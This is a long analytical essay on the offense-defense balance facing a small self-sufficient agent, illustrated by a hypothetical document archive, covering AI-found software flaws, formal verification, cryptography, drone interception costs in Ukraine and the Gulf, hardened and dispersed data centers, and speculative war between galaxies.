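The main question is whether a program ever runs out of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that it does, but Withers thinks that complex software, as people write it now, has an effectively inexhaustible supply, so better tools will keep finding more. DARPA's contest can't settle this, because it measured how many planted flaws the systems found, not how many real ones remained. Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. The archive system could search all its software with last year's best model for a tenth of last year's price, but an attacker with this year's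 best model might still find what that search missed.

Withers says he gives the danger to defenders more space because it would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. Some newer opinions are gloomier. In May 2025 Lohn thought layers of defense looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning that such layers could break down against attackers that adapt and operate at scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues in November 2026 that AI was still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

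An article in Lawfare argues that AI defends large organizations better than small ones because their networks produce more data to learn from, so automation changes least where skilled attackers go after rich targets. The archive system would have less data, though it might need less, since a network that only stores and sends documents has few normal patterns to learn.

The other argument concerns targets that used to be worth too little to attack. Three weeks of work by an expert paid $200,000 a year costs about $11,500, so an attack that needed that much work made no sense against a target worth less. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will remove the shortage of skilled labor and make far more attacks possible. A small agent that has relied on being overlooked would then need real defenses for the first time.

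### Proving that a program has no flaws

Instead of looking for flaws one by one, as assumed above, defenders can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A computer checks the proof.

Suppose the archive has a program that decides who may change a document, and its specification allows changes only with the right key. A tester could try a million requests and find that the program handles each one correctly, but the next one might fail. A proof treats the program's code as a mathematical object and shows, step by step, that no possible request can change a document without the key. A small, separate program then checks each step. If the proof is correct, even a rival with ten billion machines can't find a request that breaks the rule, so *k* is unlimited for this kind of attack.

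Lohn recommends more funding for this approach because even if AI becomes very good at finding new flaws, it can't find one in a part that provably has none, and defenders can concentrate on everything else. He notes that only a few small pieces of software and hardware are currently provably secure.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on work specific to seL4 and the rest on general tools. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take six person-years.

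At $200,000 per person-year, 20 person-years of work comes to $4 million, or about $460 per line. That is roughly 70,000 times the cost per line of DARPA's search, though the search did not guarantee that no flaws remained. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a million-line program would take more than 1,200 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length.

AI is now good at writing proofs, the laborious part of verification. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent of them came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A defender doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker will reject a wrong one. The archive system could therefore accept a proof even from a rival.

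These proofs are about mathematics, so they can't be used to estimate the work needed to verify each line of software. A famous theorem often takes a sentence or two to state, while the specification of a large program can run to thousands of lines, and somebody has to check that it describes what the owner wants. Suppose a million-line program needs 1,200 person-years of proof and 100 person-years of work on its specification. If AI cuts the proof work by a factor of 100, the total falls from 1,300 person-years to 112. Specification makes up 100 of those, so further progress in proof-writing would hardly help. The archive system's simplicity also makes mistakes in its specification easier to fix, because it is much easier to state what a document store should do than what an airline's computers should do.

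A proof covers only the properties in its specification, and it holds only if its assumptions are true. The original seL4 proof assumed there were no errors in the hardware, in the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, or in the code that was written directly in those instructions. Researchers later extended the proof to the translated program, but nobody can prove that a particular chip has no manufacturing defect. An attacker might also learn a secret key by measuring how long a correct program takes to use it.

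The proof also does not cover what people do. A program that gives access only to someone with the right key will give it to a thief who has stolen the key, and the proof will still be valid. A technician could also carry the disks out of the building, even if the access program is perfect. Verification therefore pushes a rival toward methods that may require more spending, such as bribery or burglary, and mathematics does not determine the value of *k* for those methods.

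### Cryptography and what it assumes

Cryptography, which a small agent can use to keep a secret or check that a document is unaltered, is the clearest case of a defense that needs few resources. The archive can encrypt a file in a fraction of a second with a 128-bit key, a string of 128 ones and zeros. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such keys, so a rival with 50 billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about 108 million years on average to find the right one.

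Each extra bit in the key doubles the neighbor's work and adds almost nothing to the archive's. The archive can therefore keep up with a neighbor that never stops growing, at least against this kind of attack. A neighbor that grows continuously at 30 percent a year doubles in about 2.3 years, so the archive needs to add one bit that often. In practice it would use a 256-bit key from the start. With the widely used cipher AES, that takes 14 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10 needed for a 128-bit key.

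Encryption also lets the archive leave copies with strangers who can't read them, and digital signatures let it detect forged documents. But neither can stop anyone from destroying a disk or taking the machines, and a rival that wants the hardware will erase the data it can't read.

The calculation assumes that the rival has no better method than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for most of cryptography, and Lohn also notes that people believe encryption algorithms are hard to break but can't prove it. The assumption matters most in public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets and check signatures. Its security depends on particular mathematical problems that experts believe are hard. One older system relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, but a large quantum computer could do this quickly.

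The replacements that the US government has standardized, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices instead. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is to find an especially short step between two points. The standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys small but might also help an attacker.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results found by an internal version of its model Claude. One describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the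 problem's size, but much more slowly than the time needed to try every possibility. For a problem of size 1,024, 2^1,024 has 309 digits, while 1,024 raised to the power of its base-2 logarithm, 10, has only 31. These numbers illustrate the kind of growth and aren't running times for the new attack.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards. The Record also reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch,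 though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The standards still hold, but their users have a little less reason to believe they will hold for a century, which is a serious concern for an archive meant to run forever. A rival can copy encrypted files today and wait for a better method of breaking them, and changing the key later won't protect the stolen copy. Except for documents that anyone may read, this puts the archive's files at risk, including its passwords, the locations of its hidden copies and its security plans, so it should change those three from time to time.

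The archive can also use two cryptographic systems that rely on different mathematical problems, so that a rival must break both. Like other layers of defense, they work best if they fail independently, and one powerful AI working through all of mathematics could make that less likely. Running both takes little extra computing. Replacing a broken system on every machine, and persuading everyone the archive deals with to do the same, takes a long time because it is another case of the installation problem.

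### What a small agent can't do for itself

The archive system can reduce its attack surface a good deal by deleting programs it doesn't need, verifying the few that guard its documents, and disconnecting its backup copies from the network. Lohn suggests that AI could make disconnection easier, because a system with a capable model of its own needs to fetch less information from outside. Together, these measures might take few resources, even for an agent with 2,000 machines to spare.

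Most of the remaining work depends on other people. PHP's security team took two years to agree on a repair because it had too few resources, and it admitted that the delay was an organizational failure. The websites that depended on PHP could not have learned this from their own code. Once a repair is ready, somebody also decides who hears about the flaw before the public does. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found by AI leaves that decision to the software's maintainers. They have good reason to give early notice to companies that protect millions of sites, but little reason to include a single archive.

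The archive system could do without the maintainers by having an AI write its software from scratch. A small program that does only what the archive needs would have fewer places to attack, and a tool made to break into a million PHP sites wouldn't work on it. But firms like Calif and Wiz wouldn't be looking for its flaws for free, so the archive would have to pay for every search itself. It would also still need chips, and it can't inspect the inside of a chip the way it can read a program. Making its own chips would take a factory far larger than the archive.

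Attackers can also break in through a supplier's updates. Russian hackers once tampered with updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program, and customers installed them because they trusted the source. Checking each update carefully before installing it protects the archive from a compromised supplier, but it also gives a rival that has studied the patch more days to use the flaw. The archive system cannot keep both risks small unless the supplier can prove that the update does only what it should.

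## Drones, interceptors and hardened infrastructure

Even perfect software runs on machines in a building that a rival can bomb. In early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. In a statement in Fortune (2026), the company described structural damage, lost power, and water damage from firefighting.

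AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup plans failed, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing platform Careem went down. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups, which customers were responsible for keeping. In September, AWS announced that it couldn't restart several of the sites, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

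Data centers have addresses, as Kahn (2026) points out, so attackers know where to aim. Suppose the archive system keeps its 5,000 machines in one data center, and each is worth $30,000, including its share of the power and cooling equipment. The whole archive is worth $150 million. Looking after the documents takes 3,000 machines, so the system can spend at most the value of the other 2,000, or $60 million, on defense.

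### The price of stopping a drone

Analysts often compare the two sides' expenses using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the price of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the price of that weapon. At a ratio of 2, the defender pays two dollars for each dollar the attacker spends. A lower ratio favors the defender, as does a higher *k*. If the defender has to stop every weapon, *k* is one divided by the cost-exchange ratio.

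The best-documented case is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia makes its own version and launches thousands a month at Ukraine. C4ISRNET (2026) cites an estimate that each one costs as little as $35,000. A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much, and a missile for the NASAMS air-defense system costs slightly over $1 million.

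Ukraine counters with interceptor drones, which ram an incoming drone or explode beside it. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. By early 2026 they accounted for one in three Russian aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine, and for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February.

Interceptor drones often miss. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives a success rate of over 60 percent, which would mean about 1.7 interceptors for each drone stopped. But C4ISRNET also reports about 6,300 interceptor flights in February and just over 1,500 kills, or about 4.2 flights per kill. Both figures could be right if many interceptors never reached a target and some of those came back for another flight. President Zelensky puts the cost at about $10,000 for each Shahed destroyed, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”*.

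The price of the Shahed is uncertain too. UNITED24 Media puts it at upwards of $100,000, about three times the estimate above.

Lasers cost the least per shot. Britain's defense ministry has put its DragonFire laser at about £10 a shot, but that leaves out the price of the laser itself. If a laser costs $50 million and shoots down 10,000 drones in its lifetime, the defender spends $5,000 on the laser per drone. If it shoots down only 100, that rises to $500,000. A laser is therefore a much better purchase for a defender under constant attack than for an archive that rarely sees a drone. It also has to hold its beam on one target at a time, and fog and clouds weaken the beam.

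| Defense | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio if the drone costs $35,000 | Ratio if it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, every shot hits | $3 million | 86 | 30 |
| NASAMS, every shot hits | $1 million | 29 | 10 |
| Laser that stops 1,000 drones | $50,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Interceptor drones, 4.2 flights per kill at $4,000 each | $16,800 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Interceptor drones, Zelensky's figure | $10,000 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

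The archive needed a *k* of at least 2.5, which means a ratio of 0.4 or less, against a rival that attacks only when it stands to gain. Patriots are far from meeting that requirement. Interceptor drones meet it in three of the four cases in the table, so whether they are good enough depends on whose cost figures are right. None of these prices includes radar, which a Ukrainian drone commander described to Military Times as the main constraint on interceptors.

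### Decoys and faster drones

Attackers can also raise the ratio by launching decoys. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). A defender that can't tell decoys from armed drones has to stop about 1.7 drones for each armed one. If a decoy costs $5,000, the attacker's spending per armed drone rises from $35,000 to about $38,400, while the defender's rises from $10,000 to $16,700. The ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's then rises from 0.29 to 0.44, which is enough to push the archive over its limit.

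Speed made a bigger difference. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares the number of drones Russia launched each week with the number Ukraine stopped. By May, Ukraine's interceptors had the advantage and Russian launches were about to fall. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, which fly at up to 650 kilometers an hour, and launched around 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine can build interceptors to match them, but a member of its parliament's defense committee said that making them cheaply in large numbers was a major hurdle (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026).

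Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones in September. By December 6 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed it was stopping at least 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). F-16 fighters made 40 percent of the kills, but Drapatyi said the air force was having trouble getting enough missiles for them. Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*).

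Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of the older, propeller-driven drones, the closest any defense has come so far to the full coverage Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive swarms might achieve. Ukraine lost this near-full coverage when the attacker began using drones with a different type of engine.

For a single building, the few drones that get through matter more than the cost-exchange ratio. At a 95 percent interception rate, an attacker needs an average of 20 drones for each one that arrives, which costs $700,000 at $35,000 apiece. At 80 percent, it needs five. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that these drones are still Russia's cheapest way of hitting targets, even though Ukraine shoots many of them down. A rival willing to pay $700,000 per hit could ruin a $150 million archive for a small fraction of its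 value, even if the cost-exchange ratio strongly favored the defender.

### Running out of interceptors

A defender with plenty of money can still run out of interceptors. The United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war with Iran and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Replacements take about three and a half years to arrive. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), CSIS analysts estimated that only 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors were left by late July. They warned that the shortage might force the United States and its partners to take more risks in choosing which missiles to intercept.

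Small defenders ran down their interceptor stocks fastest. Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent, according to estimates cited by Fox News from JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close US-Israeli military ties. Israel let some cluster munitions through to save its more advanced interceptors.

Ukraine is also waiting for Patriot interceptors. In June, Zelensky said that the shortage was "no longer about financing" (Reason, 2026). The United States has since approved the sale of 500 interceptors to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, but they will arrive only after 2030 (Mukhina, *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem?*, 2026). From September to November, Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 percent of the ballistic missiles Russia fired (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine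 intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, 2026).

Interceptor drones are much easier to replace. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025. But they can't stop a ballistic missile. Bahrain nearly ran out of the weapons that can, so an archive with $60 million to spend should assume it will have none.

### The value of what the defense protects

An 85-to-1 exchange may still be worthwhile if the target is worth far more than the protection, as in Tabarrok's example of the aircraft carrier. JINSA's *Burn Rate* applies this reasoning to the 12-day war of June 2025. American and Israeli interceptors cost $1.48 to $1.58 billion and the Iranian missiles cost $1.1 to $6.6 billion, so the interceptors cost between 0.2 and 1.4 times as much as the missiles. JINSA estimates that the interceptors prevented $15 billion in property damage, about ten times their cost. This estimate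 is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody can observe the damage that missiles would have done, but it would have to be far too high for the interceptors to have cost more than they saved.

This helps a rich defender more than a small one. It makes sense for the archive to fire a $3 million Patriot at a drone that would otherwise destroy $20 million worth of machines. But if the archive has only $60 million to spend, it can buy just 20 Patriots, and a rival can use them all up with 20 drones that cost $700,000 in total, leaving the archive with none for the next drone.

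### Have drones shifted the balance toward attack?

Many analysts argue that drones are small enough to slip past radar and cheap enough to give weak states and armed groups an air force. The military writer T. X. Hammes predicted that even insurgents would be able to strike across continents.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reply that in air warfare since the 1960s, missiles and sensors have been so good that a force can usually destroy anything it can see. Success has therefore gone to the side that is better at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's. This applies to drones as much as to other aircraft, and many drones are slow, fragile and dependent on radio links that an enemy can jam.

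They tested the argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's drones flew almost unopposed at first and helped destroy about a third of Armenia's tanks. But Armenia had put its air defenses in exposed positions and moved troops in the open by day. The drones lost much of their advantage when Armenia brought in newer Russian jammers and missiles, but these came too late to change the result. Drones also helped the stronger side rather than the weaker one. Azerbaijan outspent Armenia by about three to one in 2020 and had extensive help from Turkey.

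Calcara and colleagues' study covers drones of over 600 kilograms, which an air force expects to get back. For these, the argument has held up well in Ukraine. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare gave one large American model a 90 percent chance of being shot down by Russian defenses. Shaheds are different because nobody expects them to return. Russia has often lost more than 75 percent of its drones and kept launching them, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. The study also assumes that the target can hide. Troops can scatter or dig in, but a data center can't move after an attacker finds it.

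On the ground, drones have helped the defender. Small drones watch the front constantly and hit vehicles and soldiers that gather for an assault. Ukraine is building the Drone Line, a zone 15 kilometers deep in which drones attack anything that moves. A Hoover Institution essay compares the static fighting to the eastern front of 1914–1918. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they can't take or hold ground.

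That goes too far if the attacker wants to destroy something rather than occupy it. Russia and Ukraine have both struggled to advance, yet each keeps striking industry and infrastructure far behind the other's lines. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia's defense ministry said it shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, and that most of the targets were refineries and other industrial plants. So the same technology can raise *k* against an invasion and lower it against a bombardment.

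This is fairly good news for the archive system if its rival wants working machines, because the rival has to send vehicles or robots across ground that cheap drones can watch and bring the machines back the same way. But a rival that only wants to destroy the archive needs only a few drones, so either the archive has to survive the bombs or the system has to deter the attack by threatening retaliation.

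### Burial, power and repair

The simplest protection is to put the machines underground. A few meters of earth and concrete will stop the warhead of an ordinary Shahed, so the attacker needs something much heavier. To reach Iran's buried uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, the United States dropped twelve bombs of about 13,600 kilograms each from stealth bombers that no other country has. The UAE was considering underground data centers after the strikes on AWS, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

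But a buried archive still has parts above the ground. If each machine draws a kilowatt, the archive turns five megawatts of electricity into heat, which has to leave through vents or pipes. An attacker can target those to make the machines overheat. Vents and pumps are much cheaper than computers, though, so the archive could keep spares underground and replace them after each strike.

Electricity is another weak point. Without the grid, the archive's diesel generators would burn about 30,000 liters of fuel a day, or 900,000 liters a month. Solar panels don't need fuel deliveries, but producing five megawatts around the clock would take at least 25 hectares of them, plus batteries for the night, and anyone with satellite pictures could find the panels.

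Spare capacity and fast repair can make up for imperfect protection. Suppose the archive system splits its machines among ten sites of 500 each, and an attacker knocks out one working site a month. If a repair takes three months, about three sites are down at any time and 3,500 machines keep running, which is enough for the documents. If it takes six months, about six sites are down and only 2,000 machines keep running, which is too few. Cutting the repair time from six months to three has the same effect as halving the number of successful attacks.

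AWS's sites were still out of action after six months. Repairs are of little use while the attacker can strike again. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

### Defense by numbers

A network with many interchangeable parts can lose some of them and keep working. SpaceX's Starlink, for example, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. If an attacker shoots one down, others cover most of the gap. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing satellite with an SM-3 missile. Newer versions of the SM-3 cost over $10 million each, while a Starlink satellite is estimated to cost closer to $1 million. An attacker using such missiles would spend around ten times the cost of each satellite it destroyed, and would need thousands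 of missiles to destroy the whole network.

Having many parts doesn't protect a system when they all depend on the same thing. A software failure in July 2025 took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, which also disconnected some Ukrainian units on the same network. Similarly, ten archive sites controlled by one program are as vulnerable as that program.

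Ukraine's power grid has had a much harder test. By the spring of 2023, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to the United Nations Development Programme. Engineers rerouted power around the damaged substations and installed spare equipment, and Ukraine resumed electricity exports in April. In the spring of 2024, Russia concentrated on power stations and knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. Crews restored part of it before the next winter, and imports from Europe covered some of the shortfall, but many cities had long blackouts.

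Engineers could route power around a lost transformer, but that didn't help when there was too little electricity to deliver. The recovery of Ukraine's grid also depended on repair crews across the country, donated equipment and connections to neighboring countries' grids. Russia was attacking energy sites again in the winter of 2026, so crews have been repairing the grid for four years. The archive system could use the same approach, but it would need its own supply of spare parts.

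Sites also have to be far apart. The UAE's zones were separate buildings, but the same Iranian campaign could reach all of them. Christian expects more companies to keep backups in distant regions, despite the expense, and to consider the risk of war when they choose where to put data centers. But the law may require some organizations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, to keep their data inside the country. An archive system that owed its documents to one government might face the same rule.

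### What a small agent could afford

Active defenses, such as radar and interceptors, are cheapest when many things that need protection are close together. One of Ukraine's interceptor models can reach targets about 25 kilometers away. Suppose a post with a radar, interceptors and crew costs $5 million and covers everything within that distance. The archive needs one post if it is in one building, but ten if it is spread across ten sites far apart. Setting up ten posts would take $50 million of its $60 million. If 1,000 owners in a city share a post, each pays $5,000.

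Ukraine lets companies run their own air defenses. By early November 2026, their automated turrets had destroyed over 60 targets, according to a headline from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry also reported that the country's forces had stopped more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October alone. Private turrets can add a last layer of defense around a factory, but the state still makes nearly all the interceptions.

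Small sites are easier to hide than large ones. A data center that draws a gigawatt needs its own high-voltage lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Each of the archive's ten sites would draw half a megawatt, about as much as an ordinary factory or hospital, and could run on one tanker truck of diesel every ten days.

Dispersal achieves little if the attacker knows where all ten sites are. The attacker has to disable five of them to leave the archive with fewer than 3,000 machines, which costs $175,000 if one drone is enough for each. If the ten sites are hidden among 1,000 similar buildings, an attacker that bombs buildings at random will have to hit about 455 on average to disable five sites. That costs about $16 million and antagonizes the owners of the other 450 buildings. If the country's air defenses also stop 95 percent of the drones, the cost rises to about $320 million,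 more than twice what the archive is worth.

An expansionist agent can also hide in small buildings, since small sites are harder to spot however large their owner is. But a million machines would fill 2,000 such sites, and an agent that trains large AI models usually wants its chips close together with fast connections between them. The archive loses much less by spreading out, because it only stores documents and answers requests.

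So the archive can afford to hide, scatter and keep spares, but it needs a neighbor or a government to provide most of its air defense. The arrangement also depends on secrecy, which is hard to keep for centuries. Chip suppliers, fuel drivers and repair crews all know some of the addresses, and a rival that buys one delivery record may be able to trace the rest. If it does, the cost of destroying the archive drops from $320 million to about $3.5 million, even with the same air defenses. The archive's neighbors will also want the addresses, and with better reason, because they can't easily tell whether ten hidden buildings hold documents or drones.

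## Distance and war in space

On one planet, the archive system can't place its sites very far apart, and a rival that learns their addresses can reach all of them within hours. In space, the sites can be much farther apart. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, but takes 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

Almost all the resources anyone could ever use are in space, so the long-run argument about satiable agents depends heavily on the offense–defense balance there. Suppose expansionist agents settle all but a millionth of the reachable stars. If a settled region can be defended with few resources, a satiable agent can keep the remaining millionth and have everything it wants. If defense requires many more, the expansionists can return and take it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that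 if star systems are strongly defense-dominant, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely, apart from any they traded or gave away.

### Lasers between galaxies

In a 2026 talk, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighboring galaxies. Each galaxy has a single civilization, which uses the energy of all the galaxy's stars. Both civilizations have invented everything useful that can be invented, and neither can travel faster than light. They have three plausible weapons: lasers, very fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

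The lasers would draw their power from Dyson spheres, huge arrays of solar collectors around stars. Wiblin says that a whole galaxy's lasers could deliver 10^35 watts to one target, which is 10^35 joules every second. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, so the beam would do it in about two thousandths of a second, several hundred times longer than the few microseconds Wiblin gives. Either way, people on Earth would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

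Focusing the beam is a more serious problem, because light spreads out as it travels. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge assumed mirrors about 1,000 kilometers wide. By the standard formula, infrared light from such a mirror in Andromeda would spread into a spot about 29 million kilometers in radius by the time it reached the Earth. To keep the radius to 300 kilometers, the mirror would have to be nearly 100 million kilometers wide, about two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique says the mirrors would need to be at least a thousand times wider than that, but its own formula doesn't support this for a target of this size. Even spread over the larger spot, a beam of 10^35 watts would still destroy the Earth, because it would be nearly 30 billion times as intense as sunlight.

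Distance protects a defender best by making the attacker's information out of date. An attacker in Andromeda sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough for the attacker to hit them anyway, but a space habitat with engines can change course unpredictably. The table shows how far a target could be from its expected position if it changed its speed by one kilometer per second just after the attacker last saw it.

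| Distance to the target | Age of the information when the laser hits | Largest error in aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, in Earth orbit | 0.007 seconds | 7 meters |
| 225 million km, Earth to Mars on average | 25 minutes | 1,500 km |
| 100 light-years, between stars | 200 years | 6.3 billion km |
| 2.5 million light-years, between galaxies | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

To be sure of hitting a habitat in the last row, the attacker has to burn the whole area where it might be. Suppose destroying the habitat takes a billion joules per square meter, enough to melt about 10 centimeters of steel. Covering a circle 17 light-years in radius would then take about 25 years at the full 10^35 watts. If the defender had eight billion habitats spread evenly across its galaxy, the beam would destroy about 900 in that time, or one every ten days. A civilization of that size could probably build replacements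 faster.

### Projectiles and fleets

A projectile can search for its target as it approaches and correct its course until it hits. At these speeds it doesn't need explosives. But it travels slower than light, so the defender may see it coming.

Wiblin says a projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 percent of the speed of light would give up to 250,000 years of warning. Light from the launch would arrive after 2.5 million years and the projectile after about 2.78 million, so the warning would be closer to 278,000 years. At 99 percent of light speed, the warning would fall to about 25,000 years, but launching each kilogram would take nearly five times as much energy.

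These are upper limits, because the defender might miss the launch. If the first light it detects left the projectile when the projectile was one light-year away, it has 41 days left at the lower speed and less than four at the higher. Sensors placed farther out help only by spotting the projectile earlier, since their signals travel no faster than light. Wiblin's estimate of decades or centuries for a projectile that has already entered the galaxy therefore requires the defender to spot it hundreds of light-years away.

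The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors and boil off some of its surface, which pushes it sideways, and because space is nearly empty, it will then probably miss everything. The critique calculates that deflecting a projectile of a billion kilograms would take about 10^20 joules. Launching that projectile at 90 percent of light speed takes more than 10^26 joules, so even on the critique's estimate, the attacker uses a million times as much energy as the defender. An attacker could still try to overwhelm the lasers by sending more projectiles than they can track, or projectiles that split into many pieces near the target.

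Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward its destination, so the defender would see the fleet for thousands of years. Braking from high speed also takes an enormous amount of fuel. If the exhaust leaves the engine at a tenth of light speed, stopping one tonne traveling at 90 percent of light speed takes about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel. A fleet cruising at a tenth of light speed would need less than two tonnes of fuel per tonne landed, but the trip would take 25 million years. According to the critique, a magnetic sail could brake without fuel by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies, though it would give off visible radiation.

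The survivors would then have to fight a civilization with all its factories nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Wiblin therefore expects fleets to be useful only after lasers and projectiles have badly weakened the defender.

### The price of spreading out

All this assumes that the defender has prepared. A defender that keeps its people and machines around stars is an easy target for lasers. Wiblin's prepared defender pulls the hydrogen out of its stars (starlifting) and distributes it among billions of fusion-powered habitats that change course at random. It also watches the space around its galaxy, scatters dust in the likely paths of projectiles, keeps hidden weapons for retaliation, and destroys any self-replicating probes that get in.

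Wiblin thinks these habitats would use energy somewhat less efficiently than Dyson spheres. They would also be slow to work together, because a signal takes two years to make a round trip between two parts of a computer that are a light-year apart. An agent that wants to think as fast as possible needs its machines close together, where a single laser can hit them all.

The archive system would give up much less. A fusion generator that is 10 percent efficient would use about 2.5 kilograms of hydrogen a year to supply the archive's five megawatts, so the hydrogen in a ball of ice 360 meters across would last a billion years. The archive could drift between the stars on a small comet, with most of the comet's material left for repairs.

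But the civilization in Wiblin's example owns a whole galaxy, and its enemies are millions of light-years away. A small agent, such as an archive on a comet in someone else's galaxy, might be only a few light-years from the nearest laser, so it would have to rely more on hiding or on its neighbor's goodwill.

### How confident should anyone be?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete thought space combat was perhaps 80 percent likely to be defense-dominant in most respects. The commenter reasoned that space is so large that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of those resources, unless an attacker is willing to use far more. On this estimate, leaving agents with locust-like values free to compete would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, assuming they ruin everything if defense doesn't dominate.

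In the talk, Carlsmith expressed surprise at how often people tell him they are confident that defense wins in space, though he doesn't claim to know that they are wrong.

The commenter also named two ways the estimate could fail. One is that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets, because they can't change course quickly enough to dodge. A defender would then have to do without them. If a scattered civilization gets only half as much use out of its stars as a concentrated one, it loses as much as it would by devoting half its resources to weapons. This is a problem mainly for agents that want a great deal, since an agent that only maintains an archive on a comet doesn't need a Dyson sphere.

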